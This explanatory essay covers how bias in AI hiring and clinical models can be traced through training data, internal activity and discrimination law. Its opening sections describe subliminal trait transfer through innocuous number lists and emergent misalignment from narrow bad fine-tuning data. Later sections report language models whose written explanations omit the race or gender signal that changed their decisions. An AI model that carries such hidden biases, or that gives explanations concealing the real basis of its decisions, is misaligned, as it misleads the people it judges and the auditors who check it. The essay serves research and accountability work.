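Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest, without the animal instruction. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning.

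The teacher's preference apparently changes some of the digits it generates, and learning to copy them can shift the student's preferences too, even though a person reading the lists would see only numbers. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which excluding the digits on which teacher and student differed removed the effect.

The effect is fragile, though. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model. The 50.4% came from a medium-sized add-on, and the figure fell to 1% with the smallest one in that test. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Leaving out the usual system prompt during testing reduced the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the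 same original model.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reproduced subliminal learning in models that also process images. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a related method that passes on a bias by selecting entries from an existing dataset, without generating new text. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, and a preference about race or sex might not spread as easily. Still, an employer who fine-tunes a CV screener on another model's answers can't rule out an inherited bias just by reading those answers.

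In other cases, someone reading the training data can see what is wrong with it but wouldn't predict its effect on the model. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment.

Other papers have reproduced the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found the effect in all four models it tested, with each of three datasets. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the almost immediate recovery a few good examples had seemed to produce depended largely on the length of the answers in the data.

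*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the result most relevant to discrimination. Fine-tuning raised the rate of bad answers on gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model, even though every training example was appropriate in its own context. The models had carried behaviour over into contexts where it wasn't appropriate, so checking each example separately would not have revealed the problem.

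Attribution can sometimes find influential training examples that a reader would miss. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmless and bad examples, ranked the examples by their estimated effect on a trait such as "evil", and retrained without the highest-ranked ones. This substantially reduced the trait in every mixture they tried. When they trained only on high-ranked examples from the insecure-code mixture, the "evil" score was about ten times the near-1% score from the full mixture. The ranking had therefore found influential examples even though the model trained on the full mixture showed hardly any of the bad behaviour.

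### What an investigator would need

All these methods need the training data, which Liu and colleagues note that developers often keep private. They need the full dataset because a sample can miss the examples that matter. In the *Times* experiment, fewer than one article in a thousand could reverse the bias, and a random sample of 1% of the archive would have missed almost all of those articles. With the full dataset, an investigator can also retrain the model without the suspected examples, which is the strongest check on whether they mattered.

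The random seed can also change the result, so an investigator needs to compare several models trained with the suspected examples to several trained without them. An investigator who can repeat the original training run exactly could instead learn about the deployed model by removing the examples and keeping everything else fixed. If the disparity remains, similar examples elsewhere in the data may be causing it, or a design choice such as what the model predicts.

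Tracing an output to training data can take a prohibitive amount of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traced how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time, or almost eight months on a single processor, to check its attributions by retraining. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less computing, and an employer could do that with its own records. But if the bias came from pretraining, the employer would need another company's data and far more computing power to trace it.

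## Examining weights and internal activity

An investigator who has a company's model file but not its training data can still study the model. This requires white-box access, the ability to examine a trained model's weights and the numbers it calculates while processing an input.

Printing the weights is easy and explains almost nothing. Take the toy hiring model with an extra node, where h = 3 × club membership − years + 6 (or zero, if that is negative) and the score is years − h. Now double every number in the node and halve the node's effect on the score:

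h = 6 × club membership − 2 × years + 12

score = years − ½ × h

Every applicant gets the same score as before, but the weight on club membership has gone from 3 to 6. Someone who compared the two files might think the second model penalized members twice as heavily. A deep network has an enormous number of such equivalent versions.

Researchers therefore spend more time on internal activity, the numbers that the network calculates for a particular input. In a language model, each layer produces a long list of these numbers for every word or piece of a word. Researchers can often easily find a pattern in those lists that correlates with race or sex, but it is much harder to show that the pattern affects the output.

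### Probes and race in chest X-rays

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a trait from a network's internal activity. If it predicts well, the activity carries information about the trait, but the network may not use that information.

The toy model with weights of (1, 0) takes club membership as an input and multiplies it by zero. With 80% of women and 10% of men in the club, a probe that guessed "woman" for members and "man" for everyone else would be right 85% of the time. The probe can usually infer sex from the model's numbers, even though sex has no effect on anyone's score.

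Medical imaging researchers have argued over this point. In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do. They measured success by AUC, here the chance that a network gives a higher "Black" score to a random Black patient than to a random patient from another group. Random guessing scores 0.5. The networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 on three large collections of X-rays, and did almost as well on collections they hadn't trained on.

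The team couldn't work out how the networks did this. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest parts of the images to hide differences in bone density barely affected the networks' performance. The networks even succeeded on filtered images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

These networks were trained to predict race, so they don't show what a network trained to find disease would learn. To test that, Banerjee and colleagues froze the weights of a disease model and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. The new layer scored 0.86 for Black patients. They concluded that disease models probably pick up cues about race and use them in their decisions.

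The last part of that conclusion doesn't follow, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) argued in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They ran the same kind of probe on four networks, two of which had never had anything to do with medicine:

| Network behind the probe | AUC, Asian patients | AUC, Black patients | AUC, White patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
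| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Network with random weights | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A network trained on everyday photographs can't have learned to detect race in X-rays, yet the probe predicted race as well from that network as from the disease models. It also did better than chance on a network with random weights. Signs of race evidently survive almost any processing of the image, and the probe itself learns to pick them out, so a probe that fails is more informative than one that succeeds.

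Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Race was far easier to read from this network than from the ordinary disease model, but learning to predict race didn't improve the disease predictions. Race and disease appeared largely as separate patterns in the network's activity.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but they warn that their methods, which relied partly on looking at plots, could miss a weak link. When they balanced the test patients by race, age and rate of disease, the gaps in error rates for healthy-looking X-rays mostly disappeared. However, the models still did worse at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, for unknown reasons.

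Later work mostly supports their caution. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarises studies in which models for a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. The differences were larger in a foundation model, a general-purpose network that others adapt to particular tasks. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), probes on three such models predicted race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.78, and sex with an AUC of 0.89 to 1.00.

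### Removing a trait and measuring the loss

A stronger test is to remove the information and see whether the predictions get worse. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) did this for age and sex in six foundation models that process either chest X-rays or retinal photographs.

For each model, Sharma subtracted the average internal activity for patients under 60 from the average for those aged 60 or over, then calculated the same kind of difference between the sexes. This gave two directions, or patterns of change across the list of numbers. Sharma then removed the part of the activity that lay along those directions and trained a simple disease classifier on the rest. The classifier did worse in all 12 combinations of model and diagnosis.

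This result could mean that the original classifier relied on age and sex, or that removing the signs of age also removed signs of glaucoma, since glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc. To separate the two explanations, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Within the pairs, age and sex no longer help to predict who is sick. If removing the signs of age and sex still makes the classifier worse, those signs must overlap with signs of the disease itself.

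In one glaucoma dataset, removing age and sex lowered AUC by up to 0.09, but no loss was detectable among 79 pairs matched by age. Sharma concluded that the classifiers had used age and sex as shortcuts. In another dataset and in one of the X-ray tasks, a small loss remained after matching by age and disappeared only after matching by sex as well. An auditor who matched only by age would have mistaken a sex shortcut for biology.

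Sharma checked the method by planting an overlap in the data, and the method found it. But it misses effects below about 0.005, and Sharma didn't test race. The simple classifiers also stand in for whatever a hospital would install, which may behave differently. For instance, further training on the glaucoma data nearly doubled how closely one model's scores followed age in healthy eyes, without changing its AUC.

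Removal can also be incomplete. After Sharma's edits, no simple probe could detect age, but a small neural network still could. A developer who reported that a trait was "gone" might have used a probe too weak to detect it.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Sharma's test retrains the final classifier. To learn how a finished model produced an output, researchers keep its weights fixed and change part of its internal activity while it runs.

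Suppose the toy model with the extra node also takes off one point directly for membership, so that score = years − h − club membership. An applicant has six years' experience. We can run the model with her form, with a form that differs only in membership, and with mixtures of the two:

| Form | Value of h | Score | Effect of membership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-member | 0, as calculated | 6 | |
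| Member | 3, as calculated | 2 | Total effect: −4 |
| Non-member | 3, copied from the member's run | 3 | Indirect effect through h: −3 |
| Member | 0, copied from the non-member's run | 5 | Direct effect: −1 |

A matched test measures the total effect. The indirect effect is the part that passes through a chosen component, here the node h, and the direct effect is the part that takes every other route. The two parts sum exactly to the total in this example, but they may not in a deep network, because components interact.

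Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced this method to the study of language models, with gender bias in GPT-2 as their example. When GPT-2 continued the words "The nurse said that", it gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Vig and colleagues define the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio:

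total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

A model that treated "nurse" as neutral would show a much smaller change, because its ratio would start near 1.

They then looked for the components responsible. A transformer contains attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes a new one. For sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the researchers kept "she" in the text but replaced the heads' attention values with those the model produces when the word is "he". The small version of GPT-2 has 144 heads. Replacing the values in ten of them had as much effect as replacing them in all 144, and the first six chosen were in two neighbouring layers.

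This is evidence about the third sense of origin, the computation inside the model. However, it concerns pronouns in short sentences, and GPT-2 wasn't being used to make decisions about people. The location also varied between tests. When Vig and colleagues studied individual neurons with the profession sentences, the strongest effects were in the first layers and in the numbers that represent the words themselves.

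Interventions can also check a probe's findings. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe detected gender-associated wording best in the early layers of a language model. The researchers ran 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in this wording and copied activity from one version into the other, one layer at a time. Copying activity in the early layers changed the output most, which is consistent with the probe's results. But copying a whole early layer comes close to changing the prompt, so the result provides little evidence about which calculation matters.

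### Splitting activity into features

Both methods work better when the investigator already knows what to look for. An investigator who doesn't may struggle to find it by examining neurons one by one, because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity in more readable units. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each list of numbers as a sum of a few of them:

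activity = f₁ × v₁ + f₂ × v₂ + … + constant + error

Each v is a feature and each f is its strength for this input. The autoencoder is trained to keep the error small and most strengths at zero. If this works, one feature might be active on legal language and another on feminine pronouns. People then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to repair a biased classifier. They trained the classifier, based on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this data, so the classifier could succeed by learning either. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession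 only 61.9%.

To find out why, they estimated the indirect effect of every feature on the classifier's answers and kept the 67 that mattered. They call such a set of features and the connections between them a feature circuit. A person read examples for each of the 67 and judged that 55 were irrelevant to the classifier's task, such as those that promote words associated with women. The researchers then set those 55 to zero.

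| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The groups in the last column are the four combinations of sex and profession, and 50% in the middle column would mean no link with gender. The retraining used the same lopsided biographies as before but still helped, presumably because the classifier could no longer use the features that had caused its errors.

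This is the best result in this line of research, and it started from a list of causes that a person could read. The same procedure failed with neurons because almost none of them made sense. Even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, accuracy on the professions reached only 75.5%.

They also chose a fairly easy problem. Pythia-70M is tiny, the bias was as strong as it could be, and feminine pronouns are obviously irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. A feature for career breaks in a hiring model would be harder to judge, and a feature for membership of an obscure club might look harmless. The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity in an error term that nobody can interpret.

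### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that anti-bias instructions failed in hiring tests when the prompt included realistic company details. For example, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points when the prompt described the culture at Meta.

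Karvonen and Marks then tried editing the models' activity. They ran a model on made-up scenarios that signalled race, averaged its activity for each race, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. Suppose the activity for White people averages 4 along that direction and the activity for Black people averages −2. The midpoint is 1, so the edit sets the activity along that direction to 1 for everyone and leaves the rest unchanged. They did the same for gender, in every layer and at every word-piece.

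On the four open models the researchers edited, the remaining gaps were typically under one point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College, although they had not used colleges to find the direction. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers couldn't edit GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, whose weights aren't public.

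The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Where models had to explain their decisions and showed a significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for mentions of race or gender, both by keyword and with another model, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length. It changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, but did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

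The edit shows that the gap depended on information along the race and gender directions, but not what the models did with that information. Deleting the name from a CV would also close a gap caused by names, without showing how the names caused it. In the toy model with two routes from club membership to the score, setting membership to zero removes the whole four-point penalty but doesn't show that the node h was responsible for three of the points.

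We also cannot assume that the same edit will work elsewhere. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that removed about half of the racial bias from two smaller models but transferred poorly to prompts with a different format.

### A race feature in clinical models

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features connected with race in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. They ran the model on hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mention the patient's race.

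Ahsan and Wallace's first problem was that the public labels for the features came from general text. One feature labelled as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs was active on heart valve replacements. Another, labelled as highway development, concerned blood vessels, apparently because of words like "bypass". The researchers had to have a language model write new labels from clinical notes. An auditor who trusted the old labels might have removed a feature for heart surgery, or dismissed an important feature as irrelevant.

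In both models, the feature that best predicted race was active on words such as "African American". It was also active on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

Ahsan and Wallace next strengthened this feature while the models read patients' notes and answered whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening features associated with white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

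These numbers are startling but hard to interpret. The feature responds to gunshot wounds and arrests as well as to race, so strengthening it may have added a suggestion of violence directly. The researchers also chose how much to strengthen it partly by how many "yes" answers that produced. The experiment shows that the model stores race and violence close together, which is worrying, but not how much more often the model would call a real Black patient belligerent.

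Removing the feature worked in a simple task. Asked to invent patients with a given condition, the models made nearly all of them Black:

| Condition | Black patients, original model | With an anti-bias instruction | With the race feature removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

It mostly failed on more realistic tasks, in which the models read about a patient and judged whether they were at risk of a condition or should get pain medication. Changing only the patient's race significantly changed how strongly the models leaned towards "yes" in all five combinations of model and task. When Ahsan and Wallace removed every feature they could link to race, seven in one model and nine in the other, the racial difference stayed the same in three combinations and shrank slightly in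 two. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four, though it overcorrected in the cocaine task.

They suggest that in complicated notes, information about race is spread out and mixed with medical concepts. If so, an investigator would have to decide whether a feature for a medical concept, such as hypertension, is sometimes a feature for race. This is as difficult as deciding whether an input is a proxy, and for the same reason.

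### Equal decisions with unequal activity

Two studies from 2026 report internal differences between groups in models whose outputs look fair.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Yet the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups grew from layer to layer, then nearly vanished in the last one.

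To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they scaled it up and added it to the model's activity for 32 approved applications with White names. Adding it at 40 times its normal size in some of the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, so changing the name alone doesn't explain the result. Subtracting the difference from the activity for rejected applications with Black names produced few approvals.

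The toy model shows why an exaggerated push is weak evidence of discrimination. In the version where membership acts only through the node h, a member with nine years' experience loses no points. If we enter her membership as 3 instead of 1, h rises from 0 to 9 − 9 + 6 = 6, her score drops to 3 and she fails. No real applicant can be a member three times over, so this reveals a danger that the model poses to nobody with nine years' experience. (It does correctly suggest that members with less experience might be in trouble.)

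An applicant who would get the same mortgage decision under either name hasn't suffered discrimination, even if the model's middle layers represent the two names differently. A model also has legitimate reasons to represent what a name suggests, since people ask it about names. The difference still matters because it may affect decisions in another setting. For example, some hiring models looked fair in simple tests but became biased once the prompt described a real company.

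The pattern varied between models. In Qwen2.5, decisions on applications with Black names were easier to flip, and in Llama 3.1 the method didn't produce reliable decisions. In Gemma 3, sparse autoencoders found no feature for race even though changing the internal activity directly had a large effect, so a search of the features alone would have missed it.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured internal activity associated with expertise, which is closer to the reason for a decision. In each of three small models, they averaged the activity for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences by beginners, and treated the result as a direction for expertise. They then added a user's race, sex or income to career questions and measured how far the activity moved along that direction.

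It did move, but not consistently. The smallest model placed White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while a larger model from the same family placed Hispanic, Black and low-income users high. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or sex. However, reading level is a narrow measure of behaviour, because answers can be worse without being simpler.

The direction did affect decisions. When Fuentes and Mueller pushed the smallest model's activity towards expertise as it read CVs for an IT job, it recommended hiring 74.6% of candidates, compared with 49.6% normally and 24.8% when they pushed it the other way. But a push along a direction can change decisions that a model normally bases on something else, as seemed to be the case for one of the three models, Llama.

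### Why training produced the mechanism

Even if these methods worked perfectly and an investigator could describe every step from a name to a rejection, they would not show how the model acquired those steps. We know the toy model's complete mechanism, a weight of −3, but that number would look the same whether prejudiced recruiters had produced the training scores, club members really did the job worse, or an engineer had typed it in.

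Vig and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Its total effect on the profession sentences was 0.12, compared with 112 for the trained version. The bias therefore came from training and not from the architecture, but the comparison doesn't show which training texts were responsible.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the praise for diversity in Meta's description of its culture might have led the models to favour Black and female candidates. When they deleted those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size. Another possibility, which neither study tested, is a shared cause in the models' later training. That would fit the finding by Gao and colleagues that models which favour Black names tend to favour women's names too.

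Developers of open models often release versions from before and after that later training, so researchers can compare the two. Tripathy and Buckmann tested the earlier version of Gemma 3 on their mortgage applications. It approved all of them, however bad the applicant's credit, so there were no rejections to compare.

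## What courts and regulators accept as evidence

In both the United States and the European Union, a rejected applicant can win a discrimination case by proving that a practice put people like her at a disadvantage, if the company then fails to justify the practice. So the court often doesn't need to know why training gave a model its rule.

### The steps of an American claim

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned a power company that required high school diplomas and test scores for jobs that people could do well without them. In 1991 Congress wrote the steps for proving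 a disparate-impact claim into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

The applicant has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity by race, sex or another trait that Title VII covers. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have met its needs with less harm to the affected group.

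Among applicants with six years' experience, the toy hiring model with weights of (1, −3) passes 20% of women and 90% of men. Under 1978 federal guidelines, a pass rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate is only 22% of the men's, so the employer would have to prove that club members do the job worse. Even if the employer proved this, the applicant could offer an equally accurate model with a smaller gap as an alternative, if someone could train one, perhaps just by changing the random seed.

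The applicant has to prove that the screening model caused the gap in outcomes, but not what made the model that way. Title VII normally requires her to show which part of a hiring process is responsible. If she can show that the parts are "not capable of separation for analysis", however, the court may treat the whole process as one practice, a provision that seems to suit an unreadable model. The reason the model is that way matters much more in a disparate-treatment case, where an email about why someone added club membership to the formula could decide the matter.

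Disparate-impact claims about age are harder to win because the employer needs to prove only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. At least two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring these claims at all.

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, but without the help of the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit. The EEOC had earlier backed *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known case about AI hiring, as Bloomberg Government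 reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its hiring tools and was rejected every time (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The federal court in San Francisco rejected his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court cited the "sheer number of rejections", their timing, and Mobley's allegation that Workday's systems relied on biased training data.

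Those facts made the claim plausible but did not come close to proving it. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, a run of 100 would produce no offers about one time in 2,700. Among millions of applicants, some would have such a run through bad luck alone, and people who applied for jobs that suited them poorly would have one more often.

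In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. They will have to prove a significant disparate impact, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Judge Lin treated Workday's AI recommendation system as a single practice, even though employers might give its recommendations different weight. At that stage she required little more than plausible allegations.

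The plaintiffs have since had trouble getting evidence. Workday had run bias tests on Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that a magistrate judge refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand over the test data, because the company's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The ruling also protected the results and the testing code, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, and Judge Lin let it stand in June.

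Houston Harbaugh, a law firm writing for defendants, advises companies to have lawyers set up their bias tests from the start, and not to cite good results in court unless they are willing to produce the data. Workday can still mention its tests in public, since the magistrate judge held that doing so outside the litigation doesn't waive the privilege, so the plaintiffs still can't see the results. In June 2026, Workday told Reuters that it tests its products rigorously (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

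The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that the court found Workday didn't control the data, because under its contract each employer owns its own. Yet some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to workforce reports that Workday files with the government, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. The standard report counts employees by job type, race and sex, but it doesn't give their ages or show who applied and was rejected.

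Judge Lin has been more receptive to arguments about proxies. In June 2026 she allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in their employment history.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse a class action and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored or ranked most of these people. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday is right about the expert, the age claim still lacks statistical proof of a disparity, and the model's source code wouldn't supply it.

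Workday also compares employers that had turned on one of the disputed features with employers that had not. In their statements, plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers in the first group and nearly 500 in the second. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail anyway and the plaintiffs joined the lawsuit because theirs had. A proper comparison would need the pass rates of older and younger applicants at both groups of employers. Judge Lin will hear Workday's motions on 9 March 2027.

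### Indirect discrimination in the EU

The European equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. EU directives, which member states must write into their own law, define it as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. The company has a defence if it was pursuing a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the company then has to prove that it didn't discriminate.

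European courts dealt with unexplained decisions long before machine learning. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), a Danish employer paid individual bonuses in a way its staff couldn't understand, and men earned nearly 7% more than women on average. The EU's Court of Justice held that when a pay system is this opaque and women earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove the system doesn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a company in Germany twice rejected a Russian-born engineer and wouldn't tell her whom it had hired. The court held that she had no right to that information, but that a refusal to give any could count towards a presumption of discrimination.

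These rulings put some of the risk of secrecy on the company. An applicant still needs some evidence, though, and could make little use of *Danfoss* without access to average figures for each group.

The EU hasn't followed the American retreat, and it has made disparities somewhat easier to measure. Developers often lack data on race or can't lawfully use it, but the 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act broadened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

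A Dutch case from February 2025 shows that a claimant can succeed with evidence of outcomes alone. The campaign group Global Witness had placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. Well over 90% of the people who saw a receptionist advertisement were women, and well over 90% of those who saw a mechanic advertisement were men. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, took these figures to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had made an unlawful distinction by sex.

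The institute treated the figures as enough to require an answer from Meta, without needing its code or weights, and Meta failed to show that its system didn't discriminate. The complainants didn't have to find out whether the system had learned from users' clicks or something else about how it placed advertisements was responsible. However, the institute's rulings aren't binding, and a court that wanted to order a specific repair would need to know more about the cause.

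### A right to an explanation and a right to code

EU data protection law separately entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice had to decide what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

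The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use either to contest the decision. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

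In the toy model, that explanation for a rejected club member with six years' experience would be "you would have passed if you had not belonged to the club". This is more useful to her than the code and clearer than a Shapley value of −1.65. The company can work it out by running the model again with one input changed. Like the Shapley value, though, the explanation leaves out the link between club membership and sex.

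The right is also limited to decisions made by automated means. A company might argue that a recruiter made the final choice, much as Workday says its customers do. That argument won't always work, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

In September 2025, however, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program electricity companies use to check whether people qualify for a discounted tariff. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, had reported that the program was wrongly refusing some eligible people, and had asked for the code in 2018. Lower courts had refused, citing intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court held that the public interest in checking how the state makes automated decisions outweighed those objections.

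The two rulings are compatible because BOSCO applies rules that people wrote. Officials translated a regulation covering factors such as income and family size into a program, and anyone with both texts can check whether the program follows the regulation. Citron described errors in this kind of translation in 2008, and code is the best evidence of them. The same order against a deep learning system might produce only the training code.

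### Source code under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can get a high-risk system's source code only as a last resort. High-risk systems include hiring tools. Article 74(12), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, gives national authorities full access to such a system's documentation and to the data its developer used to train, validate and test it, where they need it for their work. Under Article 74(13), they can get the source code only if they make a reasoned request, the code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests and checks based on the data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

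This order makes sense for deep learning, since an authority will usually learn more about discrimination from the data and tests. It would be a poor order for BOSCO, but the Act isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. However, a developer could use the second condition to cause delay by arguing that the authority should run another test.

When Google lobbied the EU in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this claim unsubstantiated. The claim holds up fairly well for training code, but much less well for weights and training data.

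Article 74 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention weights by name, but Annex VII lets outside assessors examine trained models and their parameters after other methods have failed. However, developers of hiring tools can normally assess their own products without an outside assessor. National authorities have a general power to obtain and reverse-engineer products, and Article 74(5) lets them use it remotely. It is unclear whether that would give them a company's weights.

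None of this helps a rejected applicant directly. Only authorities have these powers, and they have to keep what they obtain confidential.

Article 74, which lets authorities demand source code, has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments that came into force a few days earlier left its text unchanged, as the version on EUR-Lex shows, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that they didn't move the Act's general starting date. But they postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. An authority can demand a hiring tool's source code only to check it against these requirements, so it will have little use for the power until December 2027.

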